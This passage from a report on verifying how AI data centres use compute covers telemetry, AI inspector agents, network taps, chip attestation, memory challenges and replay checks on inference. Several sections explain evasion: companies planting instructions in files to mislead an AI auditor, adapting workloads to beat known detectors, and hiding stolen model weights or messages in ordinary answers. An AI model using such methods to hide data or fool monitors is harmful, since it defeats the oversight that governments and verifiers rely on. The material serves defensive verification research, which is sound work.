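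Telemetry is less useful for verifying a cap on capabilities research, because much of that research is inference. Larsen and Dean's category of internal inference includes tests, coding agents and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning. The chips could behave in much the same way when they serve customers, so the auditor would still need the log to find out who was using the model and why.

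The readings may also be false, because an operator who controls the server's software can replace the counter values with invented ones, as the blog post points out. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would take a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signature from the hardware and a protected start-up process for the monitoring program. They describe their results as a lower bound because a monitor with more information should do better, but this assumes that the readings are genuine.

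*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by giving the chip fixed tasks and measuring how long they take. One task multiplies large matrices, and another checks whether data is in the chip's own memory. If the chip is busy with another job, it takes longer to answer. Such tests could help an auditor check whether chips were running a job during hours that a company logs as idle, though they could not show what that job was.

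### AI inspectors

Finding out what a job was for requires examining code and project records, and a large company produces more of these than human auditors could read. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests inspector agents, which would look for forbidden uses instead of applying a fixed FLOP limit or a list of approved models. One reader objected that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that a cheater could then persuade the verifier to ignore a real alarm.

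*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested an AI auditor that reads private files and answers the verifier's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The company first commits to a hash of every file. The auditor can then list, read and search the files, but stops if a file no longer matches its hash. On the verifier's side, another AI model breaks a broad question into many narrow ones. The company and the auditor both sign a running hash of their exchange, so the company cannot later deny what it showed the auditor.

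Rowstron tried the system on the public code for 21 computer science papers. He treated the code as secret and asked five broad questions about each paper:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production quality or a prototype?
- Does it implement all its cryptography correctly?

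Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. The system found that 18 of the 21 codebases implemented their papers, two did so partially and one did not. It found good evidence for the results of 19 papers. Rowstron inspected the five unexpected answers, and they seemed correct. When he gave the verifier a randomly chosen wrong paper for each codebase, the system answered "no" to the first two questions every time.

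He also used the system to audit his own project. A draft of his paper described limits on the number of questions, and the system detected that he had not yet added them to the code. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a company's code matches its declaration.

The answers to the other three questions were less reliable. These questions concern only the code, so giving the verifier the wrong paper should have made no difference, but 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20 percent, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. He thinks the changed answers were borderline cases.

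Rowstron then gave a coding tool full access to the papers and code. Its answers differed from 11 of the original ones, all to these last three questions. In one case, the auditor had marked a codebase as complete, but the tool found that the source files were empty. The tool and the auditor both used Google's Gemini, so this comparison could have missed errors they shared.

Deciding whether a project counts as capabilities research is more like judging the quality of code than comparing code with a paper. If the answer can change from one audit to the next, a company could challenge any finding it disliked. Inspector agents could still choose which projects humans should examine, but these tests do not support letting them make the final decision.

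The tests also left out part of the security design. The auditor is supposed to run in a protected area of a processor, but Rowstron only emulated this. The auditor also sent material from the files to Gemini over the internet. A smaller model could run inside the protected area, but would probably do a worse job.

### When the company knows how the detector works

A company can also try to fool an AI auditor by planting instructions for it in the files. Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read these instructions and may follow them. He relies on the signed record, which would preserve evidence of the attempt, and on the verifier asking the auditor to look for planted instructions. The evidence would deter a company that fears a later court case, but it would do much less to deter a state that answers to no court. The tests do not measure how often such an attack would succeed, because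 the 21 codebases came from researchers who had no reason to deceive the auditor.

Rahman and Tajdari measured what happens when the monitored party knows how their classifier works. Detection fell to 88 percent for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and to 43 percent for LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains only a small set of added weights. They call this situation "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the agency and stealing the classifier.

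*Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* argues that the normal assumption should be that evaders can examine the detector. Rival states would accept only a detector they could examine, so neither would need to steal it. Rowstron's auditor has the same problem because he publishes its code so that both sides can trust it. A company could run its own copy and change its files until they passed. A national auditor could keep its detector secret from the companies it inspects, but the secret might leak, and companies could learn from each result.

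Repeated checks help less than they would if each detection were independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again. With independent detections, an auditor who had a 43 percent chance of catching each of five hidden jobs would catch at least one 94 percent of the time. The blog post recommends publishing the detector but keeping secret when the auditor takes measurements and which samples it chooses. It also recommends adding the auditor's own power meters and network taps. The company would then have to maintain its disguise all the time and make it consistent with several independent measurements.

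### Does every plan to slow AI need these disclosures?

Lifland argues, with medium confidence, that nearly every plan to slow AI, other than switching off the chips, needs verified disclosures. He says even a rule about safeguards needs them, because a company could turn the safeguards off on hidden chips.

The claim clearly holds for some plans that don't mention computing. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. To check this, auditors would have to know which models the chips ran and decide whether each use counted as AI research. They would also have to make sure there were no other chips that they could not see.

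Another of its options, which is less clear-cut, would have companies use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Auditors would not have to separate safety from capabilities work, because any company that did capabilities research under the safety heading would share the benefits with its competitors. The government would still need to know how companies used their computing, but the AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify the allocation without audited logs if penalties were harsh.

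In a plan written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose moving talent as well as computing away from the riskiest research. A compute disclosure could show how a company allocated its computing, but not what its best researchers were working on.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* comes closest to a method that doesn't rely on a company's records. It proposes replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with copper connections that carry perhaps 100 megabytes per second. The racks could still be used to answer users, but large training runs across many racks would become much harder. Inspectors could check the cables without reading a log or deciding what any job was for.

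Auditors would still need a complete inventory, since the company could leave the fast cables in place at a hidden site. Restricting those cables would also have little effect on experiments that run within a single rack. A rack with the computing power of 100 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months.

A delay that applied only to public release would need no compute disclosures, but ChinaTalk does not count it as slowing AI.

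Lifland's claim is therefore stronger for the inventory than for the allocation. Almost every plan fails if a company has chips that nobody is watching, but only some require an auditor to sort the work by purpose. So a government that has not yet chosen a rule could start by requiring companies to account for their chips and chip-hours.

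## Recording what a cluster did when its owner is not trusted

A company's log and its chips' own readings are only as reliable as the equipment that produces them, and the company controls that equipment. A verifier who doubts the company's honesty has to capture evidence while the work is running, in a form that the owner cannot alter later. Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers:

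1. Security features inside the AI chips, which can sign records of the chips' activity.
2. Network taps beside the chips, which copy the data passing between machines.
3. Sensors beside the chips, which measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with employees.
6. The work of national intelligence agencies.

Any one of these layers, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. Combining them helps because they fail in different ways. A network tap could still catch a cheater who exploits a flaw in a chip's firmware, and an employee could still report one who defeats both. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. The three technical layers could show what a cluster did in much more detail, but only if both sides trust the equipment.

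### What a chip can attest

Many chips already check their own software through secure boot. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that the manufacturer signs approved firmware with a secret key and stores a matching public key in the chip's permanent memory. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Each program in the start-up sequence can also hash the next one before handing over control, and a protected part of the hardware stores these hashes.

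In attestation, the chip signs the stored hashes with its own secret key, and an outside verifier compares them with the hashes of the approved software. If the owner has installed a modified operating system, the hashes will not match.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing the data inside. Using one is called confidential computing. Both sides of an agreement could read a test program in advance, then encrypt their data so that only this program, running on specified hardware, could decrypt it. The hardware would sign the result, which could be just "pass" or "fail", as with an information barrier.

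Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute has used some of these in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software.

The same features could record a cluster's work. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips sign a certificate for each workload, showing, for instance, that a certain model came from certain code and data. A limited open-source version already exists. Ensuring that the set of certificates is complete is harder, because the owner could delete one or never create it. Control software that the owner cannot switch off might prevent this, but it would also have to recognise model weights and data that the owner had deliberately disguised.

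### Why chip security may not hold

Secure boot requires only that nobody overwrites the public key on the chip. Attestation, like location checks, also requires that nobody extracts the chip's secret key, since anyone who has it can sign false reports. Tee and Happel warn that physical access, which a cluster's owner has, may be enough to extract the key.

The security record of such hardware is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that protects keys, even though it had a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Security experts often told Baker and colleagues that a separate, simple part of the chip should handle security, but Nvidia's leading chips give that job to a processor that has other duties too.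 Some products have improved. Breaking into an iPhone was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

A manufacturer can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues still think that chip-based verification could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, perhaps after an agreement starts with simpler methods.

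### Separate devices that guard the chips

Some proposals, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), move the security functions to a separate device beside the AI chip. Early versions would put a whole server in a tamper-proof enclosure and prevent it from running forbidden work. The later version that Baker and colleagues describe is closer to a network tap. A device that both sides have examined intercepts the data exchanged between chips and checks whether it matches the declared work.

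A server that blocks forbidden work would do so even in a hidden data centre, where no inspector could install a tap. But whoever controlled the blocking mechanism would have power over other people's computers. Offline licensing, under which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed permission, has the same problem.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways to limit that power. An agreement could require several parties to approve any shutdown. Or a small, known set of the prover's own chips could issue the permissions while the verifier monitored all communication with those chips. The verifier would then know which chips had permission to run, but could not switch them off.

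The makers of a separate device can prioritize security over speed, which is difficult for the makers of an AI chip. They could also add some versions of the device to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would require new components around the chip, because the parts that handle its fastest communication are often proprietary or in the same package as the chip.

### The problem of mutually trusted chips

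Rival states would still have to agree on who makes the device. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect a device designed by the other's companies. Looking inside it may not settle the matter, because researchers have built hidden flaws into chips by changing how impurities spread through the silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, that such changes are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

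Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. According to Cankaya, they failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. The working paper quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that both sides could publish the designs, watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. They admit this would be difficult, especially for chips complex enough to analyse AI workloads.

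Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust. Each side would instead use processors from its own suppliers and check the other's results. The only parts they would need to inspect together are the simple ones that control where the data goes. An optical splitter, for example, can be two glass fibres fused together. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and it has no circuits that could hide a malicious function.

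### Following one request through a network tap

In Cankaya's design, the AI servers sit in a sealed-off unit, and the owner can communicate with them only through a cable fitted with a network tap. Cameras or guards watch the wiring. The tap copies everything that travels along the cable in either direction, including customers' conversations and commands from maintenance staff. If a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter, for example, the tap copies both the request and the translation.

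The tap takes the stream in groups of packets, the small blocks in which networks send data, and computes a hash of each group. One hash might cover the last lines of the translation and the beginning of an unrelated file. Because the tap does not interpret the data, it can use fixed circuits instead of software, which gives attackers very little to exploit.

The hashes then have to reach the verifier without carrying any other information. They pass through equipment the owner controls, which converts the light in the cable to an electrical signal and back. This removes any message the tap might have encoded in the properties of the light. The equipment can also send the hashes in batches or at random intervals, so their timing carries no information. The tap adds no timestamps, because someone could hide information in the last digits. Instead, the owner and the verifier each record when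 a hash arrives.

Optical splitters let the two sides check each other. The owner gets a copy of every hash the tap sends and recomputes it from a separate copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing extra. The verifier's device compares what it sent with what the owner's equipment forwarded, so the owner cannot replace a hash without being detected.

Both sides store the hashes, but only the owner keeps the traffic. The owner also writes a manifest, which might list hashes 500 to 530 as covering the answer to request 17. The manifest is only a claim, but the verifier can test it weeks later by selecting those hashes and challenging the owner to produce the data behind them. The data goes to an isolated auditing environment inside the owner's facility, which checks it against the hashes and reruns the work. If the data is missing or gives a different hash, the owner fails the challenge.

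The design records individual requests because Cankaya expects agreements to include rules that cannot be verified from totals. A state could use an approved model for a forbidden influence campaign without changing its total FLOP or the share of its computing it uses for training. Records this detailed may be unnecessary for a simple FLOP ceiling. Cankaya asks readers whether the design attempts too much.

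### Hidden messages in ordinary traffic

A cheater might hide the results of forbidden work in permitted traffic. Each packet has a header with its address and other technical details, and the sender can vary some of these details to encode data without affecting delivery. The sender can also encode data in the timing of packets.

Headers also cause a practical problem, because operators rarely store them for long and nobody can reproduce a hash that covers a lost header. Either the tap has to leave headers out of the hash, or someone has to store them, which roughly triples the storage requirement.

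A device called an active warden can remove hidden messages by rewriting packet headers and changing packet timing. Researchers at Rice University built one, NetWarden, from a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need a version in fixed circuits, which nobody has built. A warden controlled by one side could also insert its own messages. To address this risk, the Secure Gateway Device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues combines the warden with taps and has processors from both sides check the results.

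Some capacity for hidden messages would remain. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, roughly estimates it at 100 bits per second. Smuggling out a model with 70 billion weights stored at 16-bit precision would take about 350 years at that rate. But the same rate allows about a megabyte a day, or 180,000 words of plain text, so a forbidden model could stay inside the cluster and still send out a great deal of useful research. Nobody has checked the estimate against real traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough.

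*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* aims to make it infeasible to smuggle out results through the tapped wires. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that measures how much could still get out. All traffic passes through a device belonging to the verifier, which records commitments to the data in encrypted form. The prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would predict a randomly chosen output well. A better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message. For example, if a permitted model gave the next word a one in four chance, the choice of that word could carry about two bits of unexplained information.

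### Why the edge is easier to tap than the inside

A tap at a cluster's edge records traffic between the data centre and the outside world, which engineers call north-south traffic. The volume is surprisingly small. Cankaya considers a unit of 256 H100s that serves a language model and produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token travels in a package of about 250 bytes, most of it repetitive labels, so the output comes to

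385,000 × 250 × 8 ≈ 0.77 billion bits per second.

An inexpensive network card can handle ten times as much. A data centre with 200,000 such chips would send out about 600 billion bits per second, or 6.5 petabytes a day. Cankaya thinks the owner could probably store all of it.

Other edge traffic might be much larger than these answers, so Cankaya also prices a system with 100 times the capacity. It would need about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, totalling $885,000. That is about 0.01 percent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data centre built by the AI company xAI. The $885,000 covers only materials, and engineering, installation and guards would cost extra.

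Traffic between machines inside the data centre, called east-west traffic, is much harder to record. Chips that share a job exchange far more data with each other than with users, and even a small delay can slow the whole job. Cankaya estimates that taps on the storage network would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the data centre's total cost. This network carries datasets, models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and the taps could probably hash all of its traffic. Taps on the network that connects the chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the total and could record only random samples.

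An optical splitter copies the signal in a fibre-optic cable by diverting some of the light, which may leave too little for the receiver. Amplifying the light is impractical with one common type of fibre, so the owner might have to replace the transceivers at both ends.

Such splitters do not work on copper cables. Instead, either a tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on, or the switch manufacturer has to build in a monitoring port. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. Manufacturers are also connecting larger groups of chips with copper, and Nvidia's NVL72 system already links 72 chips this way.

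### Why training is harder to record than answering users

When a cluster answers users, a group of a few hundred chips can hold the model and do all the computation between question and answer. The questions and answers cross the edge of this group, so a tap there records the most informative data without touching the fast internal links.

Training depends much less on outside communication. The owner can load the data in advance, and the chips exchange corrections to the model's weights with each other after each step. The finished model may stay in storage inside the data centre. A tap at the edge might record little more than the start command and some progress reports, because the evidence that best identifies the run stays inside.

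The verifier could draw the boundary around the entire training cluster and make the owner account for everything that crosses it. This would be cheaper than tapping the internal networks but would depend heavily on the seal around the cluster. The verifier could instead tap the internal networks, but the taps would have to be close enough to the chips. A single group of Google's AI chips can contain more than 9,000 of them, so if the verifier tapped only the links between groups, an entire frontier training run could take place inside one group undetected.

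Encryption can make the traffic recorded by any network tap unreadable. This is often not a problem at the edge of the data centre, because many providers decrypt users' requests before passing them in. Where traffic is still encrypted, the owner can usually supply the keys later. But confidential computing can keep the keys inside the chips, where the owner can't access them. An agreement that included both confidential computing and network taps would therefore need a secure way to release the keys, since the recordings could otherwise be unusable as evidence.

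### Power sensors and memory challenges

External sensors can be used even when a cluster's data is encrypted, because they do not read the data. A verifier can estimate how much power the declared work should use and how long it should take. If the cluster uses more power or takes longer than estimated, its chips may also be running a hidden job.

Such estimates are imprecise, and a small percentage error in a large cluster can hide a forbidden run, as it can in a company's log. Baker and colleagues say that keeping the error small might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

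A memory challenge tests what a machine holds in memory at a particular moment. The verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces of data that should be there and measures how long the machine takes to answer. Reading from a server's own working memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), compared with 1,000 to 2,000 for fetching the data from another server and about 3,000 for reading it from a very fast disk. A slow answer suggests that the data was not in the machine's memory.

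The same method can show that a machine has little room for hidden data. The verifier fills the memory with random numbers that the owner cannot compress or predict, then asks for some of them back. If every answer is correct and on time, little space can remain for a secret model. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before, so the next job starts from a known state.

Disks make wiping a system's memory slow. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, reports on initial experiments with H200s, a successor to the H100. The firm estimates that wiping a system based on the newer GB200 would take about 24 hours. Without the disks, it estimates about 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray (a single server in a rack). If inspectors ordered a wipe once a month, the longer procedure would take up more than 3 percent of the machine's running time and the shorter one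 about 0.1 percent. Designers could keep disks out of the monitored servers, but would then have to control how models and data get back into memory.

According to Cankaya, nobody has demonstrated that a probe on the network can use response times to tell one server's memory from another's. The expected difference is larger than the normal variation on a well-tuned connection, but an ordinary connection may vary too much. The verifier might need a probe close to each group of servers, which would be more expensive than adding the function to an edge tap.

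### What engineers have built

Much of the equipment for network taps is already on sale. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and regulators can use such records as evidence against traders with a reason to hide their actions. However, the exchange operates its own equipment and does not expect a foreign intelligence service to replace a circuit in it. This example is evidence that taps can keep up with the traffic, but it is little evidence of whether they would be secure between rival states.

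Amodo Design has compared ways of tapping AI networks on signal strength, reliability and delay. It is still investigating whether optical splitters work under realistic conditions on the fastest links, which carry 53 to 112 billion signal changes per second. The result will help determine whether engineers could quickly install taps in existing data centres.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two larger trials. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a verification startup, is running a testbed with H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, controls Lucid's test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The article gives no results from either trial. Lucid's test could be especially informative because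 most published designs have never been tested against a skilled attacker.

A complete tap system still needs a lot of engineering. According to *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for a tap that hashes packets, Amodo rated only four of the 17 necessary workstreams as active and rated memory wipes as uncertain.

Work is further along on devices that limit the data rate between chips, which would serve the same purpose as the slower cables described earlier. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments showing that such limits affect training and inference differently. Amodo has also built a working prototype for individual server trays.

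### Comparing the approaches

The figures for network taps in this table are Cankaya's estimates, and nobody has confirmed them in a working system.

| Approach | Readiness | Cost | Retrofit | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | On sale, but probably not secure against states | Low if the chip has the feature, very high if flaws require new chips | Only on chips with the feature | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
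| FlexHEG | Design stage | No reliable estimate | Some versions | The makers of a device that both sides have examined |
| Tap at the edge | Components on sale, system at pilot stage | About 0.01% of the data centre | Yes | One's own processor makers and the guards |
| Taps on internal links | Uncertain on fast optical links, undeveloped on copper | 0.2–1.5% of the data centre | Partly | One's own processor makers and the guards |
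| External power sensors | Sensors exist, analysis incomplete | Up to one sensor per chip | Yes | The sensors' makers and inspectors |
| Memory challenges | Early experiments | Probes, plus lost running time | Probably | The maker of the timing probe |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available soonest | Little special hardware | Yes | Employees, informants and agencies |

A national regulator that trusts the chip's manufacturer could start with attestation, since much of the technology is already in use. Its main concern would be companies tampering with their own machines. Rival states have more reason to start with taps at the edge, because neither would have to rely on the other's chips. These taps would be easiest to try on clusters used only to answer users' queries. A pause on training would limit many clusters to this use, whereas an agreement that allowed some training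 would need the internal taps or large sealed clusters that engineers have yet to test.

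## Checking the records by running the work again

A network tap records the data that crossed a cable, but it does not confirm the owner's description of the work behind that data. A verifier can test the description by replay, which means running a recorded workload again and comparing the result with the record. Researchers have demonstrated replay on several AI models that answer users, but have published much less evidence that it works for training.

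### A challenge from start to finish

In Cankaya's design for rival states, a challenge to a recorded chatbot answer has six steps:

1. The verifier picks some of the stored hashes at random and sends them to the auditing environment in the owner's facility.
2. The owner supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching entries in the manifest and the settings of the original run.
3. Each side's own computers reassemble the request and the answer, and check them against the hashes.
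4. They run the declared model on the request with the declared settings, and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
5. They check whether the rules allowed the work, for instance whether the model is on an approved list.
6. The two sides' computers compare verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the owner has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result from the one on record, the owner may have declared false settings or the wrong job, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate.

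Replay needs fast AI chips, which could contain hidden flaws. A compromised chip that had the recorded answer could return it without doing the work, so a simpler device that the verifier trusts gives the chips the inputs but not the answer.

Replay shows only that the declared work produces the recorded output, so the design checks separately whether the rules allowed that work.

### Why the same work can give different results

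Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total even when the machine is working correctly. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it first adds the two 4s and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and its software sets the order partly by the size of the job. That size depends on the batch, the group of requests the chip processes together, so a busy server may add the numbers in a different order from a quieter one. Different generations of chip also group additions differently.

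The differences are tiny, but sometimes two possible next tokens are almost tied and rounding decides between them. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two answers can then diverge completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model set to always pick the most likely token was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

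If a verifier ignores small differences between the original results and the rerun, a cheater could hide a message in the choice between nearly tied tokens, or add unreported requests to a batch and blame the changed results on rounding. The verifier can instead measure how much variation is normal, or collect enough information to reproduce the rounding exactly.

### Measuring normal variation

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same numbers, so if the records are accurate, only rounding differences can lead to a different token. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

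Their method, Token-DiFR, scores each token by how far it falls short of the one the verifier would have picked:

score = (*a*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*a*ₒ + *T* × *g*ₒ).

Here *a* is the model's rating of a token, *g* is the random number for that token, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The small letters v and o mark the verifier's token and the owner's. If the verifier's total is 12.31 for "house" and 12.30 for "home", and the owner recorded "home", the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the total for "home" were 9.30, the score would be 3.01, which would be suspicious. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

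The verifier can score a whole answer in one pass because it already has all the tokens. Scoring typically processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer one token at a time.

The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each of nine configurations. Some configurations ran the model correctly but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which is cheaper to run. Token-DiFR separated the 4-bit models from correctly run ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

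A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the numbers inside the model and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. These fingerprints do not show that the model wrote the text, because an owner could write any message, run the correct model over it and record valid fingerprints. To detect hidden messages, the verifier still has to check how the software picked the tokens.

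Small deviations were harder to detect when the verifier had to allow for several kinds of chip. With the largest model, Token-DiFR's standard score could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Either matching the verifier's hardware and software to the owner's or giving more weight to rare large differences solved this.

One legitimate software package differed from the reference as much as some of the deliberate faults did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison. An agreement would have to specify in advance which packages count as legitimate, or owners could blame a deviation on their choice of package.

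### Limiting what an answer can smuggle out

The same scoring can limit theft of model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A separate gateway logs every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random sample of the requests.

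For each position in an answer, the verifier works out which tokens it would accept. If it would accept only one, the attacker cannot hide any information there. A choice of two carries one bit, and a choice of *k* carries log₂ *k* bits. The sum over all positions is the most an answer could hide without any token being flagged. In the experiments, about 2 percent of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those had two, a 500-token answer could hide about 10 bits.

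The researchers tested four open models on 500 prompts. For a 30-billion-weight model from the Qwen family, their detector cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of what it would otherwise be. If a data centre sent out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, and the model might have lost much of its value by then.

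It is unclear how many false alarms this would cause, because the paper gives the rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and as 1 in 10,000 in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, a 500-token answer would contain up to five wrongly flagged tokens on average at the higher rate. At the lower rate, about one answer in twenty would contain a wrongly flagged token.

This limit protects large models better than it restricts forbidden research. One terabyte over 200 days is 5 gigabytes a day, thousands of times more than the megabyte or so that Cankaya estimated could leak through packet headers and timing. Rinberg and colleagues expect actual leaks to be far below their upper limit, but sending out only experimental results would take very little capacity.

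The scheme also assumes that the logs are accurate, that the verification server has not been tampered with, and that the attacker has no other way to send data. A company defending its own model can arrange much of this itself. A verifier who distrusts the company would need independent records, such as those from network taps. Neither the company nor the verifier could rely on replay to expose a model that hides messages as part of its normal behaviour, because the replayed model would produce the same messages.

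### Reproducing every bit

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (June 2026) argues that most apparent randomness in AI inference comes from missing information about how the work ran. Cankaya tested ordinary, unmodified software on rented Nvidia chips. In one experiment, seven chip variants each ran the same prompt ten times, and each variant's ten results were identical. Results also matched across different physical chips of the same type. H100 results matched those from H200s, which use the same arithmetic circuits, but not those from the older A100s.

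Changing the number of requests in a batch often changed the results, but changing the content of the other requests never did. The only real randomness came from programs in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In the tests, this happened only with certain software for compressed models.

For software without such additions, Cankaya lists what the owner has to record:

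- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the compressed form used
- how the software divided the model among chips
- the versions of all software, including any custom programs
- the batch size at each step

While a model answers users, only the batch size changes constantly, so the owner only has to record one extra whole number per step. In a mixed batch, where the chip reads some requests while it writes answers to others, the owner also has to log each request's stage and length.

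The list covers rounding but leaves out settings such as the temperature. A longer list in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds the exact prompt, the random-number state, the order of requests and any earlier results that the server reused. According to the paper, even a full record does not guarantee an identical result if some operation is truly random or the two systems are not equivalent.

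The verifier may not need the same chips as the owner. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia chip, and tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. For the main building blocks, it exactly matched the results of four chip types when the chips used an open mathematics library. In one test, all of the roughly 71 million intermediate values compared were the same. With Nvidia's own library, 38 percent of the output values from one step on the H100 differed from the emulator's on a 100-token input, because the library had switched to a proprietary program that the emulator does not cover.

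Exact replay matters most for finding hidden work in a batch. When Cankaya reran work from one chip generation on another without emulation, changing the compression method produced differences over 20 times larger than the normal variation between chips, but changing the batch size produced differences indistinguishable from that variation. The one-pass shortcut that reduces the compute DiFR needs also failed to reveal the batch size.

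Even exact replay cannot always reveal an unreported request, because batch size does not always affect the results. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results of the stage in which the model reads its input. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses software for its V4 model that gives the same results at any batch size. This makes answers easier to reproduce, but an unreported request would leave no trace in them. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size.

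The emulator also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this kind. Nearly all the mixture-of-experts models that Cankaya tested gave identical results when rerun on the same type of chip, so the verifier could use matching hardware instead of the emulator.

Karvonen and colleagues call exact reproduction rare in practice. The two positions are compatible because they assume different levels of access. A customer checking an outside provider usually does not know its batch sizes or software versions, so the customer has to allow for variation in the results. An agreement could require cluster owners to record these details.

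### How many records to check

The verifier can replay a small sample instead of the whole archive. The formula for sampling commitments applies here too: if a share *p* of the records is false, *n* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of finding at least one. Cankaya gives these figures for different sample sizes:

| Records checked | Chance of detecting 1% false records | Chance of detecting 0.1% | Largest false share consistent with no failures, at 95% confidence |
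|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

The required sample size hardly grows with the archive, so the amount of computation stays manageable. In Cankaya's example, a verifier checks 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. This takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in under three hours at a realistic speed. Emulating the rounding on ordinary processors would take about 30 of them a full day, possibly more. A much larger audit of 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each would need thousands of processors.

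These probabilities depend on random choice, complete records and a check that always exposes a false record.

If the owner could predict which records the verifier would choose, it could cheat only on the others. The verifier therefore has to keep the selection secret until the owner has committed to its records.

Sampling also cannot find a job that left no record, so statistics from the archive are meaningful only if the taps, seals and chip inventory ensure that it is complete.

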